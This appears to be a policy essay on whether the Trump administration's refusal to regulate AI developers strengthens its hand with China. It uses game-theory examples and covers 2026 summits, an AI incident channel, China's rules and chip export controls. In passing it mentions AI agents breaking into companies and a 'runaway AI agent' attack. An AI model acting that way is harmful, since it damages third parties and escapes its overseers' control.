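Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, explained in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* how a negotiator can gain by giving up options. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else, so the buyer and the seller could settle on any price in between. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000.

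The bet works only if the seller believes the buyer can't get out of it. It must also allow a price that is better for her than her alternative. If the buyer had bet that he would pay no more than $14,000, he would have lost the house.

The political scientist Robert Putnam applied similar reasoning to diplomacy in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. A leader negotiates simultaneously with foreign governments and with the legislators and interest groups at home whose consent a deal needs. Putnam called the range of deals that could win this consent the *win-set*. A leader with a small win-set can hold out for better terms, because the legislature would reject anything less. But if the win-set is too small, no deal suits both countries. A leader may also sign in good faith and then fail to deliver because people at home won't go along, which Putnam called *involuntary defection*.

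Trump's refusal to limit AI only weakly constrains him in negotiations, because he chose the policy and can drop it whenever he likes, as Xi presumably knows. He also can't easily say that Congress prevents him from agreeing to limits, because the Congress elected in November is more willing than he is to regulate AI. A formal treaty, however, would need 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have only 56 seats. He could make better use of Putnam's argument by warning Xi that Congress will treat Chinese AI companies more harshly unless China makes concessions now.

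### When restraint is worth withholding

An example with invented numbers shows when a government gains by withholding limits on its AI developers. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers. A state that does so loses 3 but gives both states a benefit of 2, because a dangerous model could do damage in both.

| Who restrains | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
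| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −1 | +2 |
| Only B | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

Both states do better if both show restraint than if neither does. But each state is better off by 1 without restraint, whatever the other does, so neither will show restraint without an agreement.

Suppose A restrains itself first and cannot reverse the decision. If B doesn't join, A loses 1 and B gains 2. Joining would cut B's gain to 1, so B has no reason to join. If A instead passes a law that lapses unless B matches it, B gets 1 by matching and 0 by refusing, so it has a reason to join.

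The economist Michael Hoel studied this problem for pollution in his 1991 article *Global Environmental Problems*. If a country commits to extra cuts before negotiations begin, the others know it will make those cuts even if the talks fail. Failure would then hurt them less, so they can hold out for a deal that requires less of them. Hoel found that total emissions can end up higher than without the early commitment.

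This is a good argument against binding American developers unconditionally and hoping that China follows, but not for ruling out limits altogether. If A vowed never to restrain, B would get −1 by restraining alone and 0 by doing nothing, so it would do nothing. A government can bargain with limits it has not yet adopted only if the other side believes it would adopt them on some terms.

The result also changes if restraint mainly protects the state that adopts it. Suppose A's restraint is worth 4 to A, perhaps because most victims of an unsafe American model would be American, and still 2 to B. A then gains 1 by acting alone. It could threaten to do nothing unless B joins, but the threat is not credible, because A would lose by carrying it out. If A could make B believe the threat, it might gain 3 instead of 1, but threatening would be better than acting alone only if it had more than a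 one-in-three chance of bringing B in.

In a 2011 paper on delaying binding climate agreements, Julien Beccherle and Jean Tirole showed that countries expecting to negotiate later have a reason to worsen the problem now. For example, a government can promise companies future pollution permits. Because it would then pollute more if the talks failed, it can demand more for agreeing to stop. Delay therefore does more harm than a few years of ordinary pollution would. An AI power might similarly rush to build data centres before talks on limiting them. The United States and China are both expanding their computing power, but they have commercial and military reasons to do so anyway, so a bargaining motive is hard to detect.

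Each state must also expect the other to keep its side of the deal. Suppose restraint is worth 2 to each state, as in the table, but A keeps its side only with probability q. B loses 3 by restraining itself, gains 2 from its own restraint and expects 2q from A's, for a total of 2q − 1. B gains from the deal only if q is more than one half.

The companies' average score of 53% on the 2023 White House commitments is not a good estimate of q, because it measures what they disclosed about a long list of promises. China would want to know whether every leading American developer would hold back a model when this was expensive, and no study has measured that. The administration has some power to make developers do so. Mark MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) described its use of export controls over new models as a de facto licensing regime. Beijing could reasonably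 believe that Washington can stop a particular release but doubt that it would keep stopping releases under a bargain with China.

### The claim that limits would help China

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has made the administration's case by arguing that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and that nobody could check whether China kept a promise to do so. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

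The conditional law in the example works only if A can tell whether B has matched it, which is hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a company can train a dangerous model in a data centre that looks like any other. Some conduct is easier to observe. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so American researchers can test those models, and anyone would notice if a company stopped publishing its most capable ones. An agreement could start with conduct like this, but it would not cover a model that a company trained and kept to itself, which may be the most dangerous kind.

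The evidence for a Chinese refusal is less clear than Sacks suggested. China's Foreign Ministry criticised Amodei's September essay calling for slower development, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. But Amodei had also called for the United States to slow China down and keep restricting its access to advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". A government might well reject those proposals and still accept equal limits on both sides, so the ministry's reply is poor evidence of whether China would accept such limits.

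Slower American progress also might not give China the lead. The Conversation's article argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who estimates China's computing power at about a tenth of America's and compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who slows down when the boat does.

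If Sheehan is right, restraint would hurt the United States less than Trump thinks, because the country would keep part of its lead. In the example, A would gain by acting alone if its loss from doing so fell from 3 to below 2. But the comparison probably understates what Chinese companies could do without American models to copy. They do their own research, and during an American pause they could catch up with the best existing models even if they could not quickly surpass them. The argument therefore supports a modest slowdown better than a long halt.

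### The case for acting alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argued in *AI Regulation and the China Question* that American regulation can make sense even if China does not regulate. He pointed out that nobody would delay the Clean Air Act until China passed an equivalent, because Americans benefit from cleaner air whatever China does. American courts can already hold AI companies liable for fraud or trespass, regardless of how China treats its own companies. Sunstein proposed a commission that would build on such laws and go somewhat further, for instance to protect cybersecurity.

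Sunstein describes the case in which restraint is worth 4 to the state that adopts it. On climate change, he asked whether a country might help win an international agreement by holding off on its own rules, and answered, "Maybe so - but maybe not!" He thinks domestic climate rules probably encourage other countries to act, though he admits this needs a longer defence. On AI, he considered an agreement with China very important but denied that acting alone would be a mistake. He also warned that a rule could backfire if it delayed AI tools that defend against cyberattacks.

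A reader, Matt Reardon, replied that hardly anyone disputes that some rules would be worthwhile. He thinks the real argument is about rules strong enough to protect humanity from disaster, which would directly affect a race in which the winner may take everything. This is a good objection, but it also shows why refusing all limits is a blunt tactic. A long pause in training might put the United States at a serious disadvantage, so it could be worth withholding until China agrees to one. A duty to report break-ins or to let outsiders test a model is a much smaller burden, so refusing it gives the government almost nothing to trade.

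Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies. If Beijing really holds this view, the lack of an American law is an obstacle to a deal. But B would make the same demand in the example, since B does best when only A restrains itself. Neither reading supports refusing domestic limits unconditionally. American officials could test whether the request was sincere by offering a domestic rule that would take effect once China adopted a similar one.

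### What the meetings in Washington and Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. By mid-September the agreement had produced little. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, set a low standard for the Washington visit, saying the two leaders needed only to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

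*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Each promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's announcement kept the term "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

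Neither government explained what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

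The channel was still not operating in mid-November. Senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to sources in a Reuters story cited by VOA (2026), the American government's broadcaster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the Shenzhen summit to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told reporters that they were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported Xi's call for more communication and coordination on AI risks,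 but no agreement on guardrails.

Trump's announcement was a change of tone, since he had dismissed guardrails two months earlier. It is compatible with his attack on "globalist regulation" if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. To carry out such a deal, however, he would need a way to hold American companies to it. The White House Accord is voluntary, and export controls can block access to a model but are poorly suited to making a company test one properly.

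The most specific result concerned the military. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that the governments still had to decide which operations were "major" and how much human participation was enough.

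This understanding does not depend on a law for AI developers, because each government commands its own forces. That may be why it was easier to reach than limits on commercial models. It also required the governments to give up little, since few generals want a machine to decide whether to start a war.

The refusal to regulate American companies did not stop Xi from talking to Trump, but neither side made a major concession. In the example, B would agree to talks even if it thought A would never deliver, because it would lose nothing by talking.

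### What each government could send through the channel

An incident channel is useful only if officials on both sides find out about incidents. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argued in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that leading companies in both countries were not giving their governments the necessary information. No US federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to require this had stalled in Congress. The Super Intelligence Force was working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

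Google did not disclose Gemini's May break-ins until September. If one of the three affected companies had been a Chinese bank, American officials could not have warned Beijing promptly unless Google had chosen to tell them. State officials said California's reporting requirement did not cover even the Hugging Face attack.

Officials could look for problems themselves, but they have limited resources. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. They cited Stanford University's AI Index, which lists 59 notable models released by American developers in the previous year and one by British developers.

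A duty to report incidents would hardly slow developers, so refusing to impose one does little to protect the American lead, and it leaves Washington with fewer warnings to exchange for Chinese ones. Lee and Hedlin also wanted outside auditors to have a duty to report, and wanted an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay those auditors.

Even with better information, governments might still make little use of the channel. An official who described exactly how an AI agent had broken into a power company might teach a rival to do the same. The American proposal would limit the channel to national security threats, which governments have the most reason to keep secret. The channel might work better for a narrower purpose, such as telling the other side that an attack came from a runaway AI agent and not from the army. That message requires less technical detail, but the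 sender would still have to know whose agent it was.

### China's rules and its companies' promises

China already restricts what data AI developers may train on and what content their models may produce, and it requires developers to complete registration and review before offering a service to users, according to Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. But Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese officials have so far seen safety mainly as a matter of protecting the regime. A safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry includes "sensitive politics", such as questions about territorial sovereignty. A chatbot that avoids mentioning Taiwan could do well on those questions and still help someone make a pathogen.

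China's government may be extending this system to the risks that worry American researchers. Lee and Hedlin reported that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had recently called for safety testing and protection against loss of control. They also reported that the regulator and the state planning agency had sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss possible restrictions on releasing the most advanced models. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, and that it could easily adapt its existing review system for safety.

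Such measures would not necessarily slow Chinese AI. A company could keep a model's weights secret and go on training a more powerful one. China can therefore regulate releases strictly and still refuse to slow development, so the United States would be wrong to treat such rules as equivalent to a pause.

Chinese companies' promises look much like those of their American rivals, though the Chinese companies have published less. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the three had published a safety framework by December 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance.

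Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since been working with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, on a framework for releasing models. It would sort them into three zones:

- green models would be safe to publish in full;
- yellow models would need a gradual release, with access for vetted researchers;
- red models would have to wait until a review was complete.

The red zone resembles the kind of promise that several leading American developers have weakened, though it concerns release, not training. Its value would also depend on who does the reviewing. Lee and Hedlin pointed out that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models, and that authority over the industry is split among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff.

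The two governments would therefore have different problems in delivering a deal. Beijing has broad powers over its companies, but outsiders would struggle to find out whether it was using them. In the United States, journalists, employees or a congressional committee might well expose a breach, but without a law the government has less power to prevent one. An American statute would raise China's estimate of q in the example, but it would not ease American doubts about China, which would take inspections or some other evidence to resolve.

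China also uses its rules to win influence in other countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help shape international rules, because Chinese standards could otherwise make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American ones to do so. They acknowledge a view that China's diplomacy has been more show than substance. The administration does lead Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. But that group exists to protect technology, and the United States has no federal AI safety law that other countries could use as a model.

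### Leverage from chips

Advanced chips give the United States its strongest leverage over China. Chinese officials publicly insist that they have no interest in importing them, but analysts in China privately admit that the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

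Export controls give Washington leverage in negotiations with China because the government can enforce them. They are binding rules on American companies, so Nvidia cannot sell its best chips to China without a licence. Washington would still have this leverage if it passed a law regulating frontier models.

The ability to withhold chips could even make it safer for the United States to restrain its own developers first. In the example, if A has already restrained itself permanently, B gets 2 by staying out and 1 by joining. If A can penalize B by more than 1 for staying out, for instance by cutting off advanced chips, B does better to join. Hindustan Times reported that Chinese analysts think American politicians who slow their own laboratories will probably try to slow Chinese ones too, since voters would otherwise accuse them of handing China a victory.

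This works only if the penalty ends when B joins. American policy doesn't offer China that choice. Bessent has said that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that the controls would continue even if Chinese developers became more careful. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That condition depends on the chip's age, so China could meet it without doing anything about safety.

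Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but would exempt US-based companies. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely through foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and a Chinese trade expert told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had introduced. Yet neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the new Board of Trade seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would leave chips and AI out of its bargaining.

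Chip controls may also become less effective. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own. He thought it was many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators argue further restrictions will only speed up this effort. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it threatened to cut off supplies of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump lowered his tariffs and sought a truce. The current truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times.

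The Shenzhen meeting is a poor test of which kind of leverage matters more, because both had just changed. The new chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and the midterm elections 16 days earlier had made an American AI law more likely. A later deal could provide clearer evidence. If China accepted limits on its developers in exchange for chips, the leverage would have come from export controls. It would have come from Trump's refusal only if China made a concession in return for American limits. In its post, Yuyuantantian asked for such limits but offered only talks in return.
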